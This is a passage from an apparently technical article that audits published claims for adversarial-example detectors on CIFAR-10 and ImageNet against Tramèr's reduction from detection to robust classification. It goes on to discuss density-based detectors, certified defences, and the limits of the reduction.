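| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 ($L_2$) | at least 90% | 66% | at most 87.3% |
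| Mahalanobis detector, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% | at most 75.3% |
| Roth and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 66% | 79% | at least 75.3% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 10/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 76% | 30% | at most 62.1% |
| Jha and colleagues, ImageNet | 2/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 30% | 55% | at least 62.1% |

The Mahalanobis detector's 2018 results, those of Yin and colleagues, and those of Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore each still imply a better classifier than any in the 2026 review. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so a more recent classifier could have narrowed these gaps.

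The audit treats each published detection rate as a claim about every possible perturbation, but most of the papers tested only a few fixed attacks. A claim to detect only those attacks is not implausible. Feinman and colleagues' result is also only modestly above that of the best classifier of the time, so the reduction alone gives less reason to doubt it than Carlini and Wagner's successful attack does.

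### Consequences for density-based detectors

Tramèr's proof applies to any detector, including one with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Such a detector would accept only possible clean samples, so the new classifier would replace a rejected input with a nearby clean sample and return that sample's label. The new classifier would fail only where the original classifier makes an in-distribution error within $\varepsilon$ of the starting point. A robust density-based detector therefore needs an accurate density estimate and a classifier that makes almost no errors on nearby real data. The experiments on spheres and rendered objects suggest that such a classifier is hard to obtain even when the distribution is known.

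The proof leaves a detector one clear advantage over a classifier, a factor of two in distance. Defences with mathematical guarantees achieve nearly all of this advantage. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 out of 255, and a detector with 37% for changes of up to 8. When the limits are doubled to 8 for the classifier and 16 for the detector, the figures are 33% and 32%.

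Detection could also be easier in practice if robust classification needs an enormous amount of computation. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that a defence that does extra computation after seeing an input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. Their proof uses specially constructed tasks in which an input can have many valid answers, so it does not settle whether the same is true for image classification.

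The reduction also depends on how the attacker may change an input. It works for any distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, such as the Mahalanobis length of a perturbation, but not the squared length. It does not directly cover an attacker who can add content to a PDF file but not remove it, because the allowed changes are not symmetric. It also does not limit detectors that compare whole batches of queries, or detectors that only need to catch attackers who are unaware of them.
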